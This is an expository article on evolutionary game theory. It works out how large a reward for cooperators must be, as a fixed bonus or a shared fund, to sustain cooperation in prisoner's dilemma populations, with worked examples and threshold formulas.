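# Rewarding cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma population: how large the reward must be compared with the cost

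## The prisoner's dilemma in a population, and what the reward has to achieve

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners that gave it its name. Evolutionary game theory studies the game in a population where many players meet, collect payoffs, and over time copy those who earn more. Without some further mechanism, such a population tends to end up defecting. One remedy is for an outside body, such as a government, to pay players for cooperating. How large the payment must be depends on what cooperation costs, who meets whom, and how players copy one another.

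### The game

Most of the calculations use a simple version, the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The table shows the payoff to the player choosing the row, with the values for b = 2 and c = 1.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
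| Defect | b = 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Either way, the player gains exactly c by defecting. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2013) calls this property equal gains from switching. Yet two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get 1 each.

A player always gains c by defecting, so her own incentive to defect does not depend on the benefit b. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, add a bonus μ to both entries in the cooperator's row. With μ = 1, that row becomes 2 and 0, the same as the defector's, so the player has no reason of her own to prefer either choice.

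The general prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. (R traditionally stands for "reward", but it is a payoff within the game, separate from the outside payment.) In the donation game, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

The gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, need not equal the gain from defecting on a defector, P − S. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which makes the first gain 2 and the second 1. A bonus of 1.5 for cooperating would be too small against a cooperator but more than enough against a defector. It would turn the game into a snowdrift game, in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses.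 Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues (2007), in *The Shared Reward Dilemma*, point out that a fixed payment can change the kind of dilemma without removing it. In the donation game both gains equal c, which is one reason for stating results as multiples of c.

### Players who copy

In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, Hauert analyzes the simplest case, a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a fraction x of the players cooperate, a defector earns xb on average and a cooperator earns xb − c. Strategies that earn more than the population's average become more common, so the share of cooperators changes at the rate −cx(1 − x), which is negative whenever both strategies are present. With b = 2 and c = 1, defectors earn 1.8 and cooperators 0.8 when 90% of the population cooperates. When only 10% cooperate, defectors earn 0.2 and cooperators −0.8. The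 gap stays at 1, while average earnings fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

Most people deal with a limited circle, so much of the literature places the players on a network, where each plays only with the k neighbours she is linked to. A common choice is the square lattice, used in Nowak and May's 1992 spatial model and taken here with k = 4. In each round, a player either cooperates with all her neighbours or defects on all of them. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) defines her payoff for the round as the sum of her payoffs from all her neighbours.

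*Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks* (2023) treats the game as an exchange of gifts, in which a player is donor once and recipient once per round with each neighbour. A cooperator on the lattice therefore gives four gifts at a total cost of 4c, whoever her neighbours are. If two of them cooperate, she receives 2b, and with b = 2 and c = 1 she breaks even. A defector in her place would earn 4. But a cooperator surrounded by cooperators also earns 4, and a defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing, so on a network the location of the cooperators matters as well as their number.

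After a round, players may change strategy, and five update rules for doing so recur in the literature. Jiménez, Lugo and colleagues (2007) use the first rule below in *Emergence and resilience of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*. Wang and colleagues compare the other four.

- Copy the best-paid neighbour: all players look at their neighbours at the same moment, and each takes over the strategy of the highest earner if that neighbour earned more than she did.
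- Death-birth: a player picked at random vacates her place, and her neighbours compete to fill it with a copy of themselves, with chances in proportion to their fitness.
- Birth-death: a player picked from the whole population, with chances in proportion to fitness, puts a copy of herself in the place of a random neighbour.
- Imitation: a player picked at random keeps her own strategy or takes a neighbour's, with chances in proportion to fitness, her own included.
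- Pairwise comparison: a player picked at random looks at one random neighbour and switches to that neighbour's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference between them.

These rules can apply even when nobody dies or is born. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) interpret death-birth updating as learning, in which a player decides to reconsider her strategy and is more likely to learn from successful neighbours.

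Fitness here is a baseline that is the same for everyone plus the payoff from the game multiplied by the selection intensity, β. Many results hold only under weak selection, the limit in which β is close to zero and the game barely affects who copies whom. Researchers usually assume weak selection because a single game is one of many things that decide how well somebody does.

The effect of β is easiest to see in pairwise comparison. In the version that *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* analyses, a player switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own. If the neighbour earned 1 more, that probability is 50% at β = 0, about 52% at β = 0.1 and 73% at β = 1. The extreme case is always copying the neighbour with the highest payoff, where a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 100. A small change in the reward may then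 have no effect, or may change the strategy of a whole neighbourhood.

### Counting the cost and the reward

On the lattice, a bonus of 1 per interaction comes to 4 per round. If c = 1, the cost is also 1 per interaction and 4 per round, so the bonus equals the cost in either unit. But if a paper gives the reward per round and the cost per interaction, as is common, the same bonus appears to be four times the cost.

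Averaging also causes confusion, because some works divide a player's total payoff by her number of neighbours. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) gives a cooperator's averaged payoff as −c plus b times the share of her neighbours who cooperate. Her cost per round is then c however many neighbours she has, and a reward of c per round offsets it. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) averages the same way in a population where everyone meets everyone.

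| Work | How it counts | Reward that exactly repays the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reward per interaction, payoffs summed | c |
| Jiménez and colleagues | Reward per round, payoffs summed over 4 neighbours | 4c |
| Cuesta and colleagues | Reward per round, payoffs summed over the n − 1 others in a group | (n − 1)c |
| Duong and Han | Reward per round, payoffs averaged | c |

All four entries describe the same reward, which equals the full cost of cooperating for one round. Most apparent disagreements about the threshold disappear once cost and reward are measured over the same span. A total fund also has to be divided among the cooperators before it can be compared with an individual's cost. For example, a fund of 40,000c shared among 10,000 cooperators on a square lattice gives each of them 4c per round, or c per interaction.

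If every player has the same number of neighbours, summing payoffs rather than averaging them makes little difference apart from the units. Maciejewski and colleagues show that summing only multiplies the selection intensity by the number of interactions. On the lattice, β = 0.1 with summed payoffs is equivalent to β = 0.4 with averaged ones, provided the reward is converted in the same way.

When players have different numbers of neighbours, the choice between summing and averaging payoffs can change the outcome. With summed payoffs, a cooperator with twenty cooperating neighbours earns 20 and is far more likely to attract imitators than one with only two, who earns 2. Averaging gives both of them 1 and can remove the advantage that cooperation otherwise has in very uneven networks. The choice also changes the effect of a flat reward. With summed payoffs, a reward of 4 per round covers the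 costs of a player with four neighbours but only a fifth of the costs of a player with twenty.

### Four meanings of success

"Full cooperation takes hold" can mean that no single player gains by defecting, that a lone cooperator can spread, that a lone defector cannot spread, or that the population spends nearly all its time cooperating. The required reward can depend on which meaning is used.

Economists would test whether full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single player would earn more by defecting while everybody else keeps cooperating. In the donation game, this requires a reward of at least c per interaction, whatever the network. The test does not show how a population of defectors would come to cooperate. Cuesta and colleagues therefore give a separate condition for full defection to be an equilibrium. For some values of T, R, P and S, both conditions hold, so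 either state can persist.

Whether a lone cooperator can spread depends on how her payoff compares with her neighbours', so the benefit b matters again. A single cooperator on the lattice incurs a cost of 4c and receives nothing, while each of her neighbours receives b from her. If players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, her reward must therefore exceed b + 4c, as Jiménez and colleagues calculate. With b = 2 and c = 1, that is 6 per round, one and a half times her cost. Once her neighbours have become cooperators, any reward above 4c each keeps the cluster growing. Under some other rules, cooperation can spread without a reward, as it can with death-birth updating and weak selection where b/c is greater than k.

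When copying involves chance, a lone cooperator may fail even with an advantage, or succeed without one. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues therefore use the fixation probability, the chance that the whole population ends up copying a single newcomer. Selection favours the newcomer if this probability is higher than 1/N, its value in a population of N players when the game makes no difference.

Defection may not spread far from a lone defector, even though defecting pays. On the lattice without any reward, with b = 5 and c = 1, a player who defects among cooperators earns 20 instead of 16, so full cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. Her four neighbours copy her. But each of these new defectors has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 15, while cooperators a little further out still earn 16, so the players on the border copy those cooperators and defection stops at five players. Jiménez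 and colleagues find this outcome whenever c is less than b/4.

In populations where chance plays a part, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues call a strategy stable only if a lone newcomer earns less than the residents and has a fixation probability below 1/N. The second condition is needed because selection can oppose a newcomer while it is rare and still favour its eventual takeover, if its disadvantage turns into an advantage as it becomes more common. Molina and Earn (2021) construct such games in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*. Such a reversal cannot happen in the donation game with a fixed bonus when everyone meets everyone, because the payoff gap is the same in every mixture. Under pairwise comparison, fixation then works as if each type had a constant fitness, according to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). A reversal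 is no longer ruled out if the reward per head shrinks as cooperators multiply, or if the gap depends on who an individual's neighbours are.

The remaining meaning, that the population spends nearly all its time cooperating, applies when players occasionally change strategy at random. No state then lasts forever, so the reward is judged by the long-run share of time the population spends cooperating. The required share varies. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal require only that one strategy be more common than the other on average, whereas Duong and Han let the paying institution choose any target.

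We can use their model to compare all four meanings in one population. Suppose 100 players all meet one another, payoffs are averages, b = 2, c = 1, and every cooperator receives the same fixed reward. No single player gains by defecting once the reward reaches 1. For a lone cooperator to earn more than the defectors, or a lone defector to earn less than the cooperators, the reward must exceed c + b/(N − 1), or about 1.02. The extra b/(N − 1) is needed because players don't receive their own gifts, so a defector always meets one more cooperator than a cooperator does. When the reward is exactly c + b/(N − 1), the two types earn the same, and the population spends only half its time cooperating.

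To raise that share to 99%, the reward must be about 1.07 if β = 1 and about 1.48 if β = 0.1. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1.48, a lone cooperator among defectors takes over in fewer than 5 out of 100 attempts. The population still stays cooperative nearly all the time, because a lone defector among cooperators takes over only about once in 2,000 attempts.

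## Choosing how to pay: a fixed bonus or a shared fund

An outside body can give each cooperator a fixed bonus, μ, or set aside a total, ρ, and divide it equally among all cooperators. For example, a city could pay 50 euros a year to each household that composts, or split 100,000 euros a year among those households. Cuesta and colleagues compare the shared fund to games in which players do better in the minority, because each cooperator receives less as more people cooperate.

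A fixed bonus and a shared fund differ even with two players, where either payment changes only the cooperator's row of the payoff table. The changed table also determines the outcome in a large population whose members meet in random pairs and copy those who earn more.

### A fixed bonus in the donation game

With a bonus of μ, the donation game has these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
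|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c + μ | −c + μ |
| Defect | b | 0 |

A player gains c by defecting, so a bonus below c leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the bonus is above c, she does better by cooperating whatever the other player does. Wang and colleagues call the resulting game a harmony game.

A fixed bonus does not produce a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. With a benefit of b = 2 and a cost of c = 1, a bonus of 0.9 leaves a cooperator 0.1 behind a defector whatever the mixture, so cooperation dies out. Raising the bonus from 0 to 0.9 only slows that decline. At 1.1, a cooperator is always 0.1 ahead, and cooperation takes over.

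### When the two gains from defecting differ

The switch occurs sharply at c because a player in the donation game gains the same amount by defecting whether the other player cooperates (T − R) or defects (P − S). Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, show that the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors is the same in every mixture only if R + P = T + S, or equivalently T − R = P − S.

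*Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) treats the two gains as separate dilemmas. It calls T − R the strength of the "gamble-intending" dilemma, since a player who defects against a cooperator seeks the highest payoff. It calls P − S the strength of the "risk-averting" dilemma, since a player who defects against a defector avoids the lowest payoff. A fixed bonus reduces both gains by μ, so the signs of T − R − μ and P − S − μ determine the game. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Helbing and Lozano, 2009) works out where a large population ends up in each case.

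| Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Gain from defecting on a defector | Game | Outcome in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Prisoner's dilemma | Everyone defects |
| Positive | Negative | Snowdrift | Both types coexist |
| Negative | Positive | Stag hunt | Everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start |
| Negative | Negative | Harmony | Everyone cooperates |

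As the bonus rises, the smaller gain from defecting disappears first. The game therefore becomes snowdrift before harmony if P − S is smaller, or stag hunt before harmony if T − R is smaller.

#### Snowdrift

The snowdrift game is named after a story about two drivers stuck in a snowdrift, retold in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013). Each driver would rather leave the shovelling to the other, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) analyzes a version in which clearing the road is worth b to each driver and has a total cost of c, split equally if both shovel. With b = 2 and c = 1, a driver earns 1.5 by shovelling with help, 1 by shovelling alone, 2 by letting the other do it, and 0 if nobody shovels.

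Whichever type is rare has the advantage. A lone cooperator earns 1 while the defectors around it earn almost nothing, and a lone defector earns 2 while the cooperators around it earn 1.5. The population settles where two thirds cooperate and both types earn 1.33, less than the 1.5 everyone would earn if all cooperated.

The prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 becomes a snowdrift game when the bonus μ is between 1 and 2. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x + μ on average. A defector earns 5x from cooperators and 1 − x from other defectors, or 4x + 1 in total. The two payoffs are equal when x = μ − 1.

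Cooperation therefore starts at a bonus of 1, reaches a quarter of the population at 1.25 and half at 1.5, and is complete at 2. These mixtures are stable. With μ = 1.5, if the share of cooperators rises to 60%, they earn 3.3 against the defectors' 3.4, and the share falls again. If it drops to 40%, they earn 2.7 against 2.6, and it rises again. For any payoffs where raising the bonus first turns the game into snowdrift, the cooperating share in that range is (μ − (P − S)) divided by the difference between the two gains. A payer who wants only partial cooperation can therefore set the bonus to produce a chosen share, which is impossible in the donation game.

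#### Stag hunt

*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes this game from a story by Rousseau. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter does best by making the same choice as the other, so trust matters in a way it does not in the prisoner's dilemma. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so chooses hare. In a large population, hunting stag has a higher expected payoff only if more than 75% already do it. Below that share, copying leads everyone back to hare.

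A fixed bonus can also make the outcome depend on how many people already cooperate. Take T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, where the gain from defecting is 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. If a fraction x of the population cooperates and the bonus is μ, a cooperator earns 4x + μ and a defector earns 3x + 2, so cooperation spreads only if x is greater than 2 − μ. With a bonus of 1.2, more than 80% must already be cooperating, and with 1.8, more than 20%. If everyone starts by defecting, cooperation needs a bonus above 2 to spread. Once everyone cooperates, any bonus above 1 keeps them cooperating.

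Occasional random changes of strategy can move a population from one state to the other, but more easily in one direction. Skyrms reports that, when such changes are rare, a population with his payoffs spends almost all its time hunting hare. Three quarters of the hunters would have to switch by accident before stag hunting could take over, but only a little over a quarter would have to switch for hare hunting to return. In the bonus example, the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread falls below one half once the bonus exceeds 1.5, so random changes then favour cooperation.

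A payer who rewards cooperation only when both players cooperate can also create a stag hunt by accident. Helbing and Lozano point out that rewarding mutual cooperation reduces the gain from defecting on a cooperator but not the gain from defecting on a defector. In the donation game, such a reward gives cooperators a higher payoff than defectors only if the share of cooperators exceeds c/μ. Even a reward of 10c would fail in a population where fewer than 10% cooperate. A bonus meant to start cooperation must therefore also go to cooperators whose partners defect.

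### A shared fund for two players

With a shared fund, a player who cooperates alone receives all of ρ, and two cooperators receive half each. The donation game becomes:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c + ρ/2 | −c + ρ |
| Defect | b | 0 |

Against a defector, cooperating is the better choice if ρ is above c, but against a cooperator, ρ must be above 2c. Jiménez and colleagues note that the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for ρ below c, a snowdrift game between c and 2c, and a harmony game above 2c. The donation game has no snowdrift range under a fixed bonus, but it has one with a shared fund because the reward depends on what the other player does.

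In the middle range, one player may cooperate while the other defects. With b = 2, c = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 2, and neither would gain by switching alone. But two strangers have no way to agree on which of them will cooperate. If they behave alike, each must cooperate with some probability q that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

To find q, compare what a player expects from each choice. She receives b with probability q whether she cooperates or not, so b makes no difference. By cooperating, she pays c and receives ρ/2 with probability q and ρ with probability 1 − q, an expected reward of ρ(1 − q/2). She is indifferent when this equals c:

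ρ(1 − q/2) = c, so q = 2 − 2c/ρ.

A fund of 1.2c gives a cooperation probability of one third, 1.5c gives two thirds, and 1.8c gives eight ninths. Raising the fund from c to 1.5c adds twice as much cooperation as raising it from 1.5c to 2c. In a large population of random pairs, each with its own fund, q is the share of players who cooperate. This share is stable because a cooperator's expected reward falls below c when more than q cooperate and rises above c when fewer do.

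At the balance point, a cooperator expects to receive c, which is also the threshold above which a fixed bonus favors cooperation. A fixed bonus below c is too small for any cooperator, but a shared fund between c and 2c is enough for some cooperators, though not all.

In the general game, the fund reduces T − R by ρ/2 and P − S by ρ. Cuesta and colleagues show that the prisoner's dilemma then passes through snowdrift if P − S is less than twice T − R, and through stag hunt if it is more. The same dilemma can therefore pass through different games under a fixed bonus and a shared fund.

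| Payoffs | Fixed bonus for each cooperator | Fund shared by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | Switch at c | Snowdrift from c to 2c |
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | Snowdrift from 1 to 2 | Snowdrift from 1 to 4 |
| T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 | Stag hunt from 1 to 2 | Switch at 2 |

With the payoffs in the bottom row, the fund costs less than the bonus. To get a population of defectors to cooperate, the bonus must be more than 2 per head, which costs more than 4 per pair once both players cooperate. A fund just above 2 is enough, because a lone cooperator receives all of it and two cooperators receive just over 1 each, which keeps them cooperating. A payer using a bonus could match that final cost only by cutting the bonus after cooperation had spread.

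### Comparing the two

Full cooperation in the donation game costs slightly more than c per player with either a fixed bonus or a shared fund. The choice between them matters more when the budget is tight or the payer does not know c exactly.

Suppose the payer can spend at most 1.5c on each pair. A fixed bonus can then be at most 0.75c per cooperator, because both players may cooperate. This is less than c, the cost of cooperating, so everyone defects. A shared fund of 1.5c gets two thirds of the players to cooperate. Neither player cooperates in one pair out of nine, and the payer then keeps the money, so average spending is 1.33c per pair.

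A fund is also less sensitive to a mistake about the cost. If the payer believes c is 1 when it is 1.1, a bonus of 1.05 fails completely. A fund of 2.10 per pair, which would pay two cooperators the same 1.05 each, still gets about 95% of players to cooperate.

A fixed bonus does not weaken as cooperation spreads, but its total cost grows with every new cooperator. At 1.1c each, 10 cooperators cost 11c per round and 100 cost 110c. A shared fund of 110c caps the total cost, but it gives each cooperator 11c when there are 10 of them and only 1.1c when there are 100. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) similarly write that rewarding many cooperators is either very costly or, on a limited budget, ineffective. They quote the sociologist Pamela Oliver's example of an arts fund that needs contributions from only 5% of the population and can reward contributors by printing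 their names in a program. A small fund can support cooperation when only a small share of people need to cooperate. In the donation game, however, any bonus large enough to attract the first cooperator also attracts everyone else.

Because each cooperator's share shrinks as more people cooperate, a shared fund is better at starting cooperation than at getting everyone to cooperate. In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) modelled a population of 50 playing in groups of ten. If too few members of a group contributed, everyone in it risked losing their remaining money. Dividing a fixed budget among the contributors helped cooperation start, but the population then spent most of its time at intermediate levels of cooperation. The fund was only part of the reason, since contributors and free-riders can coexist in that game without any reward.

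The two forms also require different information. A player offered a bonus knows what she will receive, but the value of a share in a fund depends on how many others cooperate, which she cannot know in advance. The payer needs to know the cost of cooperating in either case, but must also know the population size to set a fund that secures full cooperation. If a population of 100 grows to 120, a fund of 110c gives each player only 0.92c, too little to keep all of them cooperating, while a bonus of 1.1c still works and costs 132c in total.

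## How large a shared fund must be when everyone meets everyone

With two players in the donation game, a shared fund starts to produce cooperation at c and gets everyone to cooperate at 2c. These amounts are much further apart in larger groups, because a lone cooperator still receives the whole fund, while a group of n players who all cooperate must split it n ways. Cuesta and colleagues work out the general case, in which each of n players meets each of the n − 1 others once per round and an outside body divides a fund ρ equally among the cooperators.

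### The two thresholds

Suppose k of the n players cooperate. Each cooperator then meets k − 1 other cooperators and n − k defectors, while each defector meets k cooperators and n − 1 − k other defectors. Their payoffs for the round are:

- cooperator: (k − 1)R + (n − k)S + ρ/k
- defector: kT + (n − 1 − k)P

If everyone defects, each player earns (n − 1)P. A player who switches to cooperation earns only (n − 1)S from the game but receives the whole fund, so she gains if

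ρ > (n − 1)(P − S).

If everyone cooperates, each player earns (n − 1)R + ρ/n. A player who switches to defection earns (n − 1)T and gives up her share of the fund, so she has nothing to gain if

ρ ≥ n(n − 1)(T − R).

In the donation game, P − S and T − R both equal c. Cooperation therefore starts when the fund exceeds (n − 1)c and becomes complete when it reaches n(n − 1)c. Cooperating for a round costs each player (n − 1)c, so the fund must exceed one player's cost to start cooperation and cover everyone's cost to complete it.

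| Players in the group | Cooperation starts above | Cooperation is complete at | Reward per head at either point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | c | 2c | c |
| 10 | 9c | 90c | 9c |
| 100 | 99c | 9,900c | 99c |
| 1,000 | 999c | 999,000c | 999c |

The fund needed for full cooperation grows roughly with the square of the group size, because a larger group has more cooperators and each has more partners. Each cooperator still receives c per interaction. If payoffs are averages rather than sums, the thresholds are c and nc.

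As with a pair, the required fund does not depend on the benefit b, unless the group is the whole population and its members copy whoever earns more. The same exception applies to a fixed bonus. In that case, with n = 10, b = 2 and c = 1, a lone cooperator earns more than the defectors only if the fund exceeds 11, and a lone defector earns less than the cooperators only if it exceeds 99. Cuesta and colleagues avoid this effect by drawing their groups from a very large population.

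### The share that cooperates in between

In that population, players form random groups of n, each group has its own fund, and the better-paid strategy spreads. Let x be the share of players who cooperate. A group contains nx cooperators on average. The payer hands out the fund unless all n members defect, which happens with probability (1 − x)^n, so the average payout per group is ρ(1 − (1 − x)^n). Dividing this by nx gives a cooperator's average reward. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when it equals the cost of cooperating:

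ρ(1 − (1 − x)^n)/(nx) = (n − 1)c.

The formula is simpler in terms of the scaled reward s, which is the fund divided by the smallest fund that makes full cooperation stable. In the donation game s = ρ/(n(n − 1)c), and the condition becomes

x = s(1 − (1 − x)^n).

For n = 2 this reduces to x = 2 − 2c/ρ, the cooperation probability for a pair. For larger groups it is easiest to solve by repeated substitution. With n = 10 and s = 0.2, putting x = 0.2 into the right-hand side gives 0.179, putting 0.179 back in gives 0.172, and the values settle at 0.168. The results for groups of ten with c = 1 are:

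| Fund | Scaled reward | Share cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 0.1 or less | 0% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 12 | 0.13 | 7% |
| 18 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 27 | 0.3 | 29% |
| 45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 72 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 90 or more | 1 or more | 100% |

From about s = 0.3 upwards, the share of players who cooperate is almost equal to s. A fund of 45 can repay five players their cost of 9 each, and about five players in ten cooperate. Smaller funds produce slightly less cooperation than this, because groups with no cooperators leave the money unspent. With a fund of 18, 16% of groups have no cooperators.

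These mixtures are stable, as they are for pairs. With a fund of 45 and a cost of 9, cooperators receive 11.2 on average if 40% of the population cooperates and 7.5 if 60% does.

Cuesta and colleagues also consider a single group whose members settle into fixed roles. With a fund of 20, two cooperators receive 10 each, but a third would reduce each share to 6.67, below the cost of 9. The group therefore has as many cooperators as the fund can cover the costs of, but the game does not determine which two players they will be.

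The same equation applies to the public goods game, in which each member of a group can pay c into a common pool and an organizer multiplies the total and shares it out. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) finds that cooperation starts when the shared fund reaches c per group and becomes complete at nc. The amounts are smaller because a contributor pays c once per round instead of once per partner. The multiplier does not affect these amounts, just as b does not in the donation game.

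The paper also analyzes a total penalty divided among the defectors, which has the same two thresholds. A lone defector bears the whole penalty, so a total of c is enough to keep a cooperative group cooperating. In a group of defectors, each bears only a small part, so the total must reach nc before cooperation can spread from a few players. Between c and nc, a shared reward produces a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors from any starting point, while a shared penalty leads to full cooperation or full defection, depending on how many cooperate at the start.

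### Players who stay away or switch at random

So far, everyone has had to take part. In *The take-it-or-leave-it option*, players can avoid an entry fee by staying out, and a small reward may then fail. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) gives formulas for this case and illustrates the model with groups of five, a multiplier of 3, a contribution of 1 and an entry fee of 0.5. If a fraction x of participants cooperate, a defector earns 3x − 0.5 on average, which is negative when x is below one sixth. With a fund just above 1 per group, cooperators and defectors earn the same amount at a value of x below one sixth, so both would do better to leave. The fund must exceed about 1.39 per group before a mixture of cooperators and defectors can last.

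Random changes of strategy matter most when the fund is just large enough for full cooperation. Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, add such changes to the public goods game and show that a shared reward then leads to a single stable share of cooperators, always below 100%. When the fund is large, this share rises with the size of the fund and falls as random changes become more frequent.

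Suppose players interact in groups of ten, and contributing costs 1 after subtracting what the contributor gets back from the pool. Players also switch strategies at random at a rate of 1% per unit of time, where one unit is the time a payoff lead of 1 takes to multiply the ratio of cooperators to defectors by about 2.7. A fund of 10 would secure full cooperation without random switching, but with it only 91% of players cooperate. The share rises to 98% with a fund of 15 and 99% with a fund of 20. The fund of 10 does worst because the cooperators' payoff lead shrinks to zero as cooperation nears 100%, so copying hardly corrects the random switches to defection.

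### When the two gains from defecting differ

In the general prisoner's dilemma, the fund that starts cooperation depends on P − S, and the fund that makes it stable for everyone depends on T − R. Cuesta and colleagues compare the two gains through the defection ratio:

ζ = (T − R)/(P − S).

In the donation game, ζ = 1. A low ζ means that cooperating costs much more against a defector than against a cooperator, so the first cooperators need far larger rewards than the last ones.

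A cooperator gives up T − R with every cooperator she meets and P − S with every defector, or x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S) on average. The fund must repay this loss to a share x of the population. As x rises there are more people to repay, but if ζ is below 1, each of them needs less. In large groups, where almost every group contains a cooperator, the balance between cooperators and defectors requires

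sζ = x − (1 − ζ)x².

If ζ is at least one half, the right-hand side rises until x = 1, so more cooperation always requires a larger fund. If ζ is below one half, the right-hand side peaks below x = 1, at x = 1/(2(1 − ζ)). Beyond the peak, the loss per cooperator falls proportionally faster than the number of cooperators grows, so more cooperation requires a smaller fund.

The table gives the share that cooperates in large groups when cooperation starts from a low level.

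| Scaled reward | ζ = 2 | ζ = 1 | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% | 25% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 29% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 give ζ = 2, and 62% of players cooperate with half the fund needed for full cooperation. If P and S are nearly equal, as in many network studies, ζ is very large and the share of cooperators approaches the square root of s, or 71% with half the fund. With ζ = 0.2, even a fund large enough to keep everyone cooperating gets only a quarter of players to cooperate.

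### The jump to full cooperation, and the way back

The payoffs T = 8, R = 7, P = 5 and S = 0 give ζ = 0.2. A cooperator loses 1 against each cooperator and 5 against each defector, which averages 5 − 4x when a share x of the population cooperates. Since T − R = 1, s is the fund per member and per interaction, and the fund needed to support a share x is x(5 − 4x).

| Share cooperating | Average loss per cooperator | Fund needed per member |
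|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 62.5% | 2.5 | 1.5625 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If the payer raises the fund gradually from zero, cooperation reaches 25% at s = 1, 50% at 1.5 and 62.5% at 1.5625. Any further increase takes it all the way to 100%. At 62.5%, each cooperator loses 2.5 relative to a defector and receives 1.5625/0.625 = 2.5, so both earn the same. At 80%, the same fund pays each cooperator 1.95, but the loss has fallen to 1.8, so cooperators earn more than defectors and continue to increase.

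If the payer then cuts the fund, cooperation stays complete down to s = 1, a cut of 36%. Below that, a player among cooperators gains by defecting, and each new defector increases the loss of those who still cooperate. Cooperation then falls to about 25%, the share that a fund of this size supports when cooperation starts low. The same fund can therefore support about 25% or 100% cooperation, depending on the population's history, an effect known as hysteresis.

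The general formula follows from solving the quadratic equation for x:

x = (1 ± √(1 − s/s_c))/(2(1 − ζ)), where s_c = 1/(4ζ(1 − ζ)).

With ζ = 0.2, s_c is 1/0.64 = 1.5625. At s = 1 the square root is 0.6, so the solutions are x = 0.25 and x = 1. At s = s_c the square root is zero, and both solutions equal 0.625. The formula has no solution for a larger fund, so cooperation spreads until it reaches 100%.

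Between s = 1 and s = s_c, the lower solution is stable and the upper one is a tipping point. At s = 1.5, the stable solution is 50% cooperators and the tipping point is 75%. A population that starts with 70% cooperators therefore falls to 50%, while one that starts with 80% rises to 100%. A payer who could get cooperation above the tipping point by some other means would not need to raise the fund to s_c.

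The same pattern appears in groups of ten, which *Rewarding cooperation in social dilemmas* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007) plots for ζ = 0.2. With the payoffs above, cooperation starts when the fund exceeds 45, and full cooperation is stable from 90, but a population that starts with few cooperators needs a fund of about 141 to reach full cooperation. We can see why by setting the fund at 120 and calculating what one player gains by cooperating when a given number of the other nine do.

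| Others who cooperate | Her share of the fund | Her loss in the game | Net gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 45 | 75 |
| 2 | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | −3 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 7 | 15 | 17 | −2 |
| 8 | 13.3 | 13 | 0.3 |
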